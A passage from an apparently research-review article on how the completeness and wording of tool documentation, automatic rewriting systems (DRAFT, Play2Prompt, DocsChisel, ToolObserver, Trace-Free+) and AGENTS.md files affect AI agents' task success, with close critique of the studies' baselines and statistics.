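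These results fit the idea that a missing fact can make a task impossible or leave the model to guess, however the rest of the documentation is worded, while persuasive wording changes which tool the model chooses when several would work. Faghih and colleagues tested only identical tools, so their experiment does not show whether the same phrase could lead a model to choose an unsuitable one.

### From planted defects to ordinary use

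The harm from missing facts in practice depends on how often documentation lacks an important fact, how often a request depends on that fact, and how often the model then fails. Planted-defect experiments measure the third rate and set the first two at or near 100%. Suppose the documentation for 10% of a company's tools lacks an important fact, 20% of requests to those tools depend on it, and the model fails on 60% of those requests. If requests are spread evenly across the tools, the missing facts cause failures in only 1.2% of all requests.

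Huang also chose difficult defects. From 100 candidate tools, Huang selected 20, favouring rules that a competent engineer would not guess and that would cause silent errors if broken. One rejected candidate required a date range with both ends filled in. Luna followed that rule even when the description omitted it, so the omission did no harm. Still, Sol solved the tasks for four of the final 20 tools almost perfectly with the degraded descriptions.

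The types of defect are realistic, however. Huang cites a 2020 study of programming libraries in which, for 86% of the parameters that had a rule, the rule appeared in the code but not in the documentation. But many such rules are easy to guess, and the study does not show how often a missing one causes an agent to fail.

Some defects that nobody planted are just as damaging. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial services whose documentation gave examples of accepted values but not the full list. In one people-search service, the value "vp" returned 28,417 records, while "vice_president" returned no records and no error. On tasks that needed an unlisted value, twelve models failed in all 88 attempts. When the researchers added the full list to the schema, this failure occurred in none of 89 attempts. However, they had deliberately looked for parameters with this problem,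 and some of the researchers work for Monid, which provides access to the services.

Repairs to ordinary defects have usually brought smaller gains. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. They found contradictions in public skills, such as instructions that described a feature the code lacked, and built 49 tasks around them. They repaired one contradiction per task by changing either the text or the code.

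The share of checks passed rose by 13.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.5 for Qwen3.6-35B and 2.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's score did not change on 30 of the 49 tasks. The agents had read the faulty skill in 97% of runs, but DeepSeek worked around the fault far more often than the other two models. These gains probably overstate the benefit for ordinary requests, because Fan and colleagues wrote each task so that the most direct solution would run into the fault.

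## Experiments that add or remove parts of tool documentation

In some experiments, researchers start with ordinary documentation and add or remove whole parts of it, such as usage examples or explanations of parameters. They don't know in advance whether those parts matter, whereas researchers who deliberately introduce a defect usually choose a fact they expect the agent to need. Adding or removing whole parts is closer to a developer's decision about how much to write.

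### Documentation or demonstrations

In 2023, most developers taught a model to use tools by putting demonstrations in the prompt, each with a sample request and the correct sequence of calls. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether documentation could replace these demonstrations. Its main models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-002, are now long outdated, so the results matter mostly as the starting point for later work.

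On three benchmarks with 7 to 20 tools, gpt-3.5-turbo did about as well with documentation alone as with documentation and 10 to 16 demonstrations. Without demonstrations, adding documentation raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.9% on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 0% to 63.4% on NLVRv2, where the model had to combine image-analysis tools to check a statement about two pictures.

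Hsieh and colleagues also created tools that no model could have known by renaming 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line software. They wrote 50 questions that each needed at least two of these commands. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's commands that were right with the share of required commands it produced. With neither documentation nor demonstrations, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13. It scored 0.19 with the best set of demonstrations, 0.45 with documentation alone, and 0.42 to 0.44 with both.

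A few demonstrations cannot cover 200 commands. In one case, the model had to set a port, which no demonstration showed. It wrote "-P", as in a familiar Linux program, but the new command required "--port", which was in the documentation.

Hsieh and colleagues then cut off each command's documentation at different lengths. Scores rose up to 600 words and fell beyond that. They attribute the drop to the models' difficulty with long text. Longer entries may also have left room for fewer commands, since the prompt could not hold the documentation for all of them.

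### Expanding the descriptions of 202 tools

Hasan and colleagues, whose survey found defects in nearly all MCP tool descriptions, also tested whether repairing them helps agents. To expand the descriptions of 202 tools on 18 servers, they first had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each one to cover the tool's purpose, usage guidelines, limitations and parameters. They then ran each tool on at least two tasks, one meant to succeed and one meant to fail or return nothing. GPT-4.1-mini used the logs to write examples and complete the limitations. For instance, a request for one day of share prices returned nothing because the tool needs different start and end dates.

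Facts like this came from running the tools, so the experiment tests the effect of more complete documentation and provides little evidence on whether wording the same facts better would help.

Hasan and colleagues tested the new descriptions on *MCP-Universe*, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains that agents carry out through real MCP servers. Tasks have an average of 3.3 automated checks, and a task counts as completed only if it passes all of them. Because one run of the benchmark costs $75 to $600 per model, they took the results with the original descriptions for GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 from the benchmark's own study. They ran both the original and new descriptions only for Qwen3-Next, a smaller open model.

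The paper reports that success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps increased by 67.46% and performance regressed in 16.67% of cases. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, with task counts inferred from the paper's percentages.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40 | +17.5 | +32.5 | +17.5 | +15.0 |
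| Location navigation | 45 | +22.1 | +6.7 | 0 | +2.2 |
| Repository management | 33 | +15.1 | +15.2 | Did not run | 0 |
| 3D design | 19 | +5.3 | −5.2 | 0 | +10.5 |
| Browser automation | 39 | +2.6 | −2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Web searching | 55 | 0 | −1.8 | −9.1 | +7.3 |

The 5.85 points that the paper describes as a median "across all models and domains" is the median of the four models' overall gains, which were 11.26, 6.06, 5.63 and 0.57 points. The median of the 23 completed combinations in this table, which the paper's wording seems to describe, is 2.57 points.

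Most of the benefit came from finance, which makes up only 17% of the benchmark. With the expanded descriptions, the four models together completed 57 more tasks, 33 of them in finance. In the other five domains combined, the success rate rose by about three percentage points.

The regressions are weaker evidence than the 16.67% figure suggests. It represents 4 of 24 combinations of model and domain, and in three of those four the model lost a single task. Qwen3-Coder, for example, completed four 3D-design tasks instead of five. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 fell from 15 web searches to 10, but the researchers had replaced the benchmark's search tool because its free version allowed too few queries, so the new tool may have caused the drop. Tiwari (2026), in *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, advises developers to measure after every rewrite because "One in six makes things worse". Measuring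 is sensible, but one in six is the share of model and domain combinations that got worse, not the share of individual rewrites that do harm.

### Borrowed baselines

Some of the gains are also doubtful because their baselines come from the earlier study. In repository management, GPT-4.1 completed 6% of tasks and Qwen3-Coder 3% with the original descriptions in that study, and both scored about 15 points higher in the new one. But Qwen3-Next, the smallest of the four models, completed 18% with the original descriptions when Hasan and colleagues ran it themselves, and the expanded ones made no difference. Some other change between the two studies, such as in the servers or the agent software, may have made these tasks easier for every model.

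The same problem affects their suggestion that better descriptions let a small model match a much larger one. They cite finance, repository management and location navigation, where Qwen3-Next with expanded descriptions matches or beats Qwen3-Coder. But Qwen3-Next already scored higher than Qwen3-Coder's borrowed baseline in all three domains with the original descriptions.

Qwen3-Next therefore provides the best evidence, because it used the same software and search tool with both versions. It completed 36 of the 231 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the expanded ones, a statistically significant gain of 5.6 percentage points. Six of the 13 additional tasks were in finance. To fit the text into this model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the researchers included only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, so this result comes from a partial expansion.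 They acknowledge that random variation between runs may explain part of the differences they observed.

### Did the agents work harder?

A step here is roughly one call to the model. Dividing the steps per task by the success rate gives the steps an agent used per completed task, including steps from failed tasks.

| Model | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, expanded | Steps per completed task, original | Steps per completed task, expanded |
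|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.8 | 14.1 | 39 | 54 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.3 | 14.8 | 30 | 59 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 7.0 | 61 | 33 |

The reported 67.46% increase in steps is again the median of four models' changes. Steps rose by 54% for GPT-4.1, 81% for Qwen3-Coder and 102% for GLM-4.5, all compared with borrowed baselines. They fell by 26% for Qwen3-Next, the only model with its own baseline.

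However, another breakdown in the paper shows that 74% of Qwen3-Next's tasks took more steps with the expanded descriptions. Both figures could be right only if the remaining quarter of tasks became at least 12 steps shorter on average. It is therefore unclear whether fuller descriptions make agents take more steps.

Hasan and colleagues interpret the extra steps as deeper exploration. In one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, but still failed the task. The average share of checks passed rose by four to six points for each model, so some of the extra steps produced partial progress.

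Tiwari recommends the number of calls as the main measure of a description's quality, arguing that it worsens before the success rate does. But a developer who looked only at the number of calls would have rejected the new descriptions tested with GPT-4.1. With them, the model's steps per task rose by half, but its success rate rose by slightly more, so it took about the same number of steps per completed task.

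### Leaving out parts of the expanded descriptions

To find out which parts mattered, Hasan and colleagues repeated five of the combinations with some parts left out. They chose three in which the full expansion had helped and two in which it had hurt. The last column pools the results from all five, using task counts calculated from the percentages.

| Parts included | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 | All 192 tasks |
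|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 21% |
| All five parts | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% | 30% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% | 27% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% | 27% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% | 26% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% | 26% |
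| Purpose and parameter explanations | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that no combination of parts is best everywhere. The results in the table fit that conclusion, but many of the differences are tiny. In 3D design, the best and worst versions differ by two tasks. The researchers also used the same tasks to pick the best version for each combination and to compare them, so some of the winners probably came out ahead by chance.

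In the pooled results, descriptions that gave a tool's purpose plus just one of guidelines, limitations or examples came within about four points of the full expansion. Descriptions that gave the purpose plus parameter explanations did no better than the originals, probably because the schema already gives the model each parameter's name and type. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* likewise found no visible harm from removing parameter descriptions.

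In finance, the agent completed four more tasks with the short version, which contained only purpose and guidelines, than with the full expansion. The guidelines for the share-price tool told the model to include trading days in the requested range and to set the end date one day later than expected. The full expansion also listed the tool's limitations, including a remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1-mini had evidently flagged a conflict in its source material for the agent instead of resolving it. Hasan and colleagues suggest that such remarks diluted the useful advice, which is plausible, but they did not test the full description without the remark.

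Leaving out the examples lowered the pooled success rate by 2.6 points, or five tasks, and the researchers found no significant difference in any of the five combinations. With only 19 to 55 tasks in each, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic reported a large gain from examples, but its published examples supplied conventions missing from the rest of the documentation. In the MCP study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote all five parts with the same logs as input, so the guidelines and limitations may already have contained most of what the examples showed.

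### One field at a time

Lu and colleagues made smaller changes. Their survey of 14 datasets had identified 17 kinds of information, or fields, in tool documentation. They ran their experiments on WorkBench, a benchmark with 26 tools for office tasks such as managing email and calendars. To test a field, they removed it if the documentation already had it and wrote it by hand if not. They based the additions partly on the tools' code and the correct outcomes of tasks, so some may have suited these tasks unusually well.

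The experiments used GPT-4o in all five of the benchmark's domains and repeated the data-analysis tasks with GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also compared a single agent with a system of several cooperating agents. Adding or removing one documentation field changed the success rate by an average of 6.34 points, up or down.

In the three domains that the paper reports in full, only 6 of the 17 fields had an effect in the same direction every time. Removing the tool's name, its task domain, the type of value it returns, its response template or the labels for optional parameters always lowered GPT-4o's success rate. Adding the conditions for calling the tool always raised it, by between 0.75 and 11.25 points. Adding labels for required parameters raised the success rate by 2.5 points in data analysis and 0.75 in calendar tasks, but lowered it by 5.61 in email tasks.

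Differences between models were even more common, with the direction of the effect differing between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 12 of the 17 fields. Lu and colleagues conclude that different models rely on different information and that no fixed documentation suits them all. They cite this as a reason for a system that rewrites documentation for a particular agent.

### Could the reversals be chance?

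If none of the 17 fields had any effect, each measured change would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Three changes would all have the same sign a quarter of the time, so about 4 of the 17 fields would agree across three domains and about 13 would disagree across three models. The researchers found that 6 agreed across domains and 12 disagreed across models. Chance alone would cause six or more fields to agree across domains about 23% of the time.

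This calculation ignores changes of exactly zero. It also ignores that all the changes in one setting share a baseline, so one lucky baseline run can push many of them in the same direction. Still, the reversals are about as frequent as they would be if the fields had no effect. The paper reports no repeated runs for these experiments, although the team ran its rewriting system's evaluation 15 times in each setting.

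The changes are large enough to suggest that some of the effects are real. In data analysis, the reported changes are multiples of 1.25 points, which would fit 80 tasks run once each. The average change of 6.34 points would then be about five tasks. For chance to produce an average that large, about half the tasks would have to come out differently when the agent ran twice with the same text, and few agents vary that much. However, a few fields with large effects could have raised the average while the rest had no effect.

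A field that does nothing and a field that helps some models but harms others would both produce frequent reversals, so counting the directions of the effects cannot distinguish them. Some of the reversals look like noise. Removing the sentence that explains what a tool does helped either the single agent or the group of agents and hurt the other, and it is hard to see why that sentence would do harm. These experiments therefore do not establish that Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, works better without labels for optional parameters, even though its success rate rose when the researchers removed them.

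The six fields with consistent effects provide better evidence, because GPT-4o did better with the information than without it in all six cases. If each effect were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in 64. However, five of the six tests removed a field, and if the baseline runs scored high by chance, every removal would look harmful.

### How complete should documentation be?

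Neither study supports filling in every part of a template. In the MCP study, success rates with the full expansion stayed the same in 6 of the 23 completed combinations and fell in 4. In both studies, models benefited from facts they could not get from the rest of the documentation, such as the rule about end dates in the finance guidelines or the conditions for calling a tool in WorkBench. Information that repeated the schema helped much less in the MCP study.

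Longer documentation also uses more tokens, especially if the agent takes more steps as well. If a developer doubles the text and the agent takes ten steps instead of six, the documentation uses more than three times as many tokens. The expanded MCP descriptions were so long that the researchers had to shorten them for Qwen3-Next and leave out the examples for the browser tools with every model.

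Given these drawbacks, the short versions in the MCP study look attractive. Descriptions containing only the purpose and guidelines resulted in 52 completed tasks out of 192, compared with 57 for the full expansion and 41 for the original descriptions. The comparison with the original is uncertain for the same reason as those with other borrowed baselines, but Hasan and colleagues ran both the short and full versions themselves, so comparing those two avoids this problem.

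## Trials of automatic rewriting

Developers often cannot tell which fact is missing from a tool's documentation, or which sentence matters. Several research teams have therefore built systems in which a language model rewrites the documentation. These systems differ mainly in the evidence they give the model. Some provide only the existing text, while others add the results of calling the tool or records of tasks that an agent failed. Comparing them helps show whether agents benefit from better wording or from new facts, because a model given only the existing text can only guess at undocumented rules.

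EasyTool (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is the simplest of these methods. It uses a model to condense a tool's existing documentation into a short, structured instruction and add guidance on usage. When Lu and colleagues applied it to 74 tools, it cut the documentation from an average of 153 tokens to 83 and took about 14 seconds per tool. EasyTool never calls the tools, so it cannot detect errors in the original text.

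### Learning from trial calls

*From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRAFT, a method in which a model tries out each tool and rewrites its documentation. The model invents a user's request, calls the tool to fulfil it and compares the result with the documentation. It then suggests changes, rewrites the text and proposes what to try next. Each new request must differ from the earlier ones, so that the calls cover more of the tool's behaviour. The process ends after five rounds, or sooner if a new version closely resembles the last one.

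DRAFT doesn't check whether an agent succeeds more often with the new text. Performance rose over the first few rounds of rewriting and then fell. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant information. On 100 requests about films, GPT-4o made the required calls in the right order 88% of the time when DRAFT could stop early, and 80% of the time when DRAFT always ran all five rounds.

The size of DRAFT's benefit depends on the baseline. With the original documentation, GPT-4o scored 71% on the film requests, and 74% when it also used a search method that lets the model go back and try another path. On 57 requests about music, the same two baselines scored 28% and 65%, and DRAFT scored 70%. That is a gain of 42 points over the first baseline but only 5 points, or three requests, over the second.

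*Play2Prompt* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries calls to a tool until one succeeds, then writes a question that this call would answer. The question, call and answer become a usage example for the prompt and a test for the next stage, in which the system revises the tool's description and keeps the versions that help an agent answer the most questions. The system favours questions that the agent got wrong with the original documentation. In one case, the documentation listed two required parameters named start_date and end_date, while the tool accepted optional ones named from and to. The system found the right names after several failed attempts.

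Fang and colleagues also tested the new descriptions and the new examples separately, with three models on two benchmarks. The descriptions alone raised scores by 1.3 to 4.0 points, and the examples alone by 1.9 to 4.9.

To test whether trial calls can recover missing information, the Play2Prompt study deleted about half of the parameter descriptions on one benchmark. GPT-3.5's score fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and the system brought it back to 87.3%. The system raised this model's score by 5.5 points with the full documentation and by 9.5 with the incomplete version, so it probably recovered some of the missing information. For the other three models, the gain was about the same or slightly smaller with the incomplete version.

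### Learning from failed tasks

Trial calls show how a tool behaves, but not how an agent misuses it during a longer task. DocsChisel, the system that Lu and colleagues built after their study of documentation fields, starts from tasks with known correct answers. It improves one tool at a time:

1. Run the agent with the original documentation on tasks that need the tool. Keep the records of failed runs, and measure the success rate on a separate set of validation tasks.
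2. Have a model compare each failed run with the correct calls and identify the documentation fields that may be responsible.
3. Decide whether to add, remove or refine each of these fields.
4. Write new documentation, starting again from the original so that mistakes do not build up over successive versions.
5. Run the agent with the new version. Keep the version as a candidate if it does at least as well as the original on the validation tasks. Save notes on which edits helped, for use in later rounds and with related tools.
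6. After five rounds, choose the candidate with the highest validation success rate, or the shortest if several tie.

On 829 held-out tasks, DocsChisel raised the success rate by an average of 95.89% relative to the original documentation. Tasks that agents rarely completed before heavily influence this average, because a rise from 5% to 15%, for example, counts as a 200% gain. Across the nine task domains alone, the average relative gain was 194.22%.

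Lu and colleagues give absolute success rates as numbers only for a GPT-4o agent on data-analysis tasks, where they compared three models for rewriting the documentation. They show the agent's success rate with the original documentation only in a chart.

| Model that wrote the documentation | Agent called exactly the right tools | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.50% | 21.25% |
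| GLM-5 | 73.75% | 35.63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.75% | 56.25% |

Estimated from the paper's relative figures, the success rate on these tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer was about 31% after one round of rewriting and about 32% after five rounds without the saved notes. If the comparison with EasyTool and DRAFT used the same tasks, the better of the two would have scored about 34%, roughly 22 points below DocsChisel.

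Some of this advantage may come from the model that rewrote the documentation. Lu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for DocsChisel but ran the published software for EasyTool and DRAFT. If that software kept its usual writing models (GPT-4o for DRAFT), the comparison favoured DocsChisel. With GPT-4o as the writing model, DocsChisel's success rate was 21.25%, well below the estimate for the better of the two competitors.

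The system also selects its final text using little evidence. There were 207 validation tasks for 74 tools, or about three per tool (somewhat more in practice, because some tasks use several tools), so chance could easily determine which version it chooses. The held-out tasks keep such luck from inflating the reported results, but they do not make the selection more reliable.

DocsChisel takes 12.65 minutes per tool, compared with 2.26 for DRAFT. Lu and colleagues report that DocsChisel uses about 4,500 tokens per tool, slightly fewer than DRAFT. That count must exclude the agent's test runs, since the loop needs about 80 per tool.

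### Tools with almost no documentation

In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on tools with little or no useful documentation. In their system, ToolObserver, an agent attempts whole tasks, then an editor model reads the records of these attempts and updates the tool descriptions. When the same tools appear in many tasks, the editor also sees the correct answers or scores for a set of training tasks. It writes descriptions from separate batches of records and keeps the points that recur across batches.

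In one test, the researchers replaced function names with meaningless ones and deleted all the descriptions. GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% with Play2Prompt's. In another version, they kept the description of what each function does but removed all information about its parameters. GPT-5 at first completed no tasks, because it kept calling the functions without any inputs. With ToolObserver, GPT-5's success rate rose to 86%, close to its 95% with full documentation.

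These gains may partly reflect practice on the test tasks. The agent attempted each task, the editor revised the descriptions, and the agent was then scored on the same task. The editor could record a call that had already worked, although it did not see the correct answer.

In a chess test with separate training games, the agent chose one of three engines at each turn. The engines differed only in strength. With full documentation, GPT-5 always chose the strongest. It did so 24.9% of the time with uninformative descriptions and 29.1% of the time with ToolObserver's. ToolObserver barely detected the difference in strength from records of play, although a developer could have stated it in one sentence. GPT-5's chess rating still rose from 1572 to 1756, perhaps because it chose the middle engine more often.

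On a difficult search benchmark, the gain from ToolObserver depended on which tools the agent had. When the agent had only specialised search tools, ToolObserver raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it reached with full documentation. When the agent could also search the whole collection, accuracy rose only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with full documentation. This second gain closed 0.3 points of a 6-point gap, although Hallinan and colleagues describe it as recovering a significant part of the gap.

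### Five methods on the same tools

Each of these teams reports that its system beat earlier ones, but they used different tools, writing models and agents. Huang compared five methods, all of which could change only the text, on the 20 degraded descriptions in SPRING-5. Huang reimplemented EasyTool and DRAFT, so the results for these two may differ from those of the original systems. "Gap closed" is again measured from the degraded description to the ideal, and mostly reflects how many more tasks the agent got right.

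| Method | What the writing model reads | Gap closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | The schema alone | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% |
| DRAFT | Results of its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% |
| Online loop | 24 records of agent runs, one at a time | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% |
| Batch rewrite | All 172 records at once | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% |
| Batch rewrite with labels | All records, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% |

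The first three intervals include zero, so the experiment does not establish that those methods helped. The batch rewrite closed 31.9 points more of the gap than EasyTool (interval 13.6 to 53.5) and 22.5 points more than DRAFT (6.3 to 43.3).

Huang then varied how many records the batch method read. It closed 14.2% of the gap with one record per tool, 24.9% with three and 34.0% with all records. With one record per tool, it did about as well as the online loop, which closed 10.6% in the same run. The procedure stayed the same while the amount of evidence changed, so the comparison supports the view that new information helps more than rewording.

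Correctness labels probably helped because many of the wrong answers in SPRING-5 were silent failures, which are hard for the writing model to detect without a label. But the labelled method also rewrote the text over several rounds, so the labels may not explain its whole advantage. Huang treats this method as an upper limit because developers rarely have such labels in real use. It still fell far short of the hand-written honest descriptions, which closed nearly all of the gap.

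In one version of the batch method, Huang held back 30% of the training tasks to test whether the new text was better than the old before adopting it. This left the writing model with fewer records to learn from, so this version closed 8.5 points less of the gap (0.7 to 19.4).

EasyTool's result of 1.0% is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary documentation, because Huang deliberately chose rules that are hard to guess. A method that read only the schema had almost no chance of supplying them.

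### Trace-Free+ and gains without trial calls

Guo and colleagues did find gains from rewriting without trial calls. To build their system, Trace-Free+, they first improved the descriptions of 991 tools by applying general writing guidelines and then adding rules drawn from an agent's failed runs. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write similar descriptions. In the first stage of training, 90% of the examples included a summary of the agent's runs. In the second, only 10% did, so the model practised writing mostly from the original description and schema alone. The trained model rewrote the descriptions of 4,585 tools it had not seen in training, without calling any of them.

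One of these tools scores how easily people can get around a place on foot. Its original documentation described the "format" parameter with text copied from a film database, "(movie, series, episode)". Trace-Free+ replaced this with an instruction to enter "json" or leave the field empty. It also added the valid ranges for latitude and longitude, and stated that the options for cycling and public transport accept only the value 1.

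The main test used StableToolBench, a benchmark of requests that need one or more online services. A model first divides each request into steps. At each step, the agent chooses a tool and fills in its parameters, and the software then runs the correct tool even if the agent chose another. The next step therefore starts from the right information, so an early mistake does not make the descriptions of later tools look worse than they are. A request counts as completed only if the agent gets every step right, so the agent receives no credit for correcting a mistake.

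A step counts as right if the agent chooses the correct tool and the call runs successfully, so the scoring can miss silent failures.

The table gives the share of requests that GPT-4.1 completed. The film and music requests come from the same benchmark that Qu and colleagues used for DRAFT.

| Description | Multi-step | Single-step | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 59.2% | 49.5% | 34.9% |
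| Rewritten from guidelines | 41.5% | 61.6% | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| Trained without run summaries | 44.1% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 44.7% |
| Trace-Free+ | 44.6% | 60.7% | 74.9% | 49.3% |

On multi-step requests, Trace-Free+ gained 11.1 points over the original text, while simple rewriting from guidelines gained 8.0. On single-step requests, rewriting from guidelines did slightly better than Trace-Free+. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to their training requests, which needed three tools on average.

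The version trained without the run summaries scored within two points of Trace-Free+ on StableToolBench, but 17 points lower on the film requests. The benefit of experience with other tools therefore varies widely between benchmarks.

The multi-step averages also give equal weight to three sets of requests, although one has only 61. On this smallest set, GPT-4.1 completed 17.6% of requests with the original text, 30.6% with the guideline rewrite and 41.8% with the version trained without run summaries. Those 61 requests account for about three quarters of that last version's average gain over the original text.

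The gains were smaller on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares an agent's calls with an answer key. Trace-Free+ raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by up to 1.4 points, to 86.4%. Guo and colleagues call this the largest absolute gain, though they also report a gain of 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benefit was greatest when the researchers added up to 150 tools to those available for each StableToolBench request. In that test, Trace-Free+ improved the success rate over the original descriptions by an average of 60.89% in relative terms.

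Rewriting without trial calls may have helped here and not in SPRING-5 partly because Huang's agents had a single tool in the main comparison, while Guo's had to choose among several. In a sample of media and finance tools, 3.3% of the original descriptions explained when to use the tool and when not to, compared with 97.2% of those from Trace-Free+. A model can often work out when to use a tool from its name and purpose, so restating a description can make similar tools easier to tell apart without adding any hidden rule.

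Rewriting without trial calls can also add information. The writing model can draw on common knowledge, such as the valid range for latitude, and its original training data may have included documentation for popular services. In the same sample, the share of descriptions that stated limits on parameters rose from 9.9% to 94.2%. That figure includes all stated limits, whether or not they are correct, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent some. An invented limit could stop an agent from making a valid call.

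Trial calls had also improved the schemas that Trace-Free+ read. Before the experiment, Guo and colleagues had an agent call the StableToolBench tools and correct schemas with missing parameters, unsupported parameters or wrong types. They used the corrected schemas with every description, so the comparison is fair. But a developer who applies Trace-Free+ to an untested tool may give it a faulty schema, whose errors the system could not reliably detect.

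Rewriting from text alone is therefore most promising for tools that follow familiar conventions and have accurate schemas. A company's internal tool with an unusual rule is more like the tools in SPRING-5, and the rule has to come from someone who knows it or a system that can observe it.

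## Trials of written guidance in real software projects

Many software developers now write down their project's unusual rules for coding agents in a text file named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. The file sits at the top level of the repository (the folder that holds the project's code), and the agent's software adds it to the prompt at the start of every session, whatever the task.

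A typical file describes how the project is organised, lists the commands for installing, building and testing it, and sets rules for style and design. Developers hope this will help agents find the right files sooner, run the right commands and write code that fits the project. Many agents also have a command that makes the model inspect the repository and write the file.

### The ETH Zurich evaluation

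Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, 300 real issues from 11 popular projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the researchers could test only files written by models. For the second set, CTXBENCH, they collected 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. These files averaged 641 words. Agents had one attempt at each task in each condition, and a task counted as completed if the agent's code passed every test.

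The table gives the success rates on CTXBENCH.

| Agent and model | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. On SWE-bench Lite, the model-written files lowered the average success rate by about half a point. On CTXBENCH, the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, with a p-value of 0.21. Those two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 6 points, so a large average benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model, accounts for 11 of the 13 additional tasks that the four models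 completed.

The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones, by 4.2 points. (Gloaguen and colleagues give this margin as 7%, which is the relative difference.)

Model-written files raised the agents' cost per task by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. Cost did not clearly depend on the length of the file. The agents also took more steps, which probably accounts for much of the extra cost.

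### Following instructions without doing better

With a guidance file in the prompt, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more of the project, and used project-specific tools more often. They called the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Part of that gap must arise because the projects whose files mention uv are the ones that use it.

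An instruction can raise the success rate only if it changes an action that decides whether the tests pass. If a file tells the agent to run the whole test suite after every edit, an agent that would have run the relevant test anyway produces the same code but costs more to run. Other instructions improve things that the tests don't check. For example, a naming rule may make the code easier for the project's maintainers to accept without raising the success rate.

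Eight of the 12 developer-written instruction files included an overview of the repository, as did nearly all the files written by three of the four models. Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with an overview as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it although the text was already in its prompt.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the model-written files mostly repeated information found elsewhere in the project. To test this, they deleted the other documentation and example code from the CTXBENCH projects and reran three of the models. The model-written files now raised success by an average of 2.7 percentage points, or about 11 of 414 attempts. This small gain fits the idea that the files help when the agent cannot find the same facts elsewhere.

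The researchers also retested GPT-5.2 after removing one kind of content at a time from the model-written files. Removing the overview, the advice on tools or the advice on testing did not significantly affect success, but removing the testing advice reduced the cost by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The researchers recommend that developers include only instructions that the agent needs and the project's README lacks, such as an unusual convention.

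Rewriting the task description had a much larger effect. Many of the original descriptions for CTXBENCH were vague, so the researchers had a model rewrite each one in a standard format, with steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and a precise specification. When they did the same for SWE-bench issues, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. However, the model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct fix. The researchers told it not to reveal the solution, but also to specify any messages the new code should print. The gain therefore came from extra information about the task as well as clearer writing.

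### Two agents and three ways of supplying guidance

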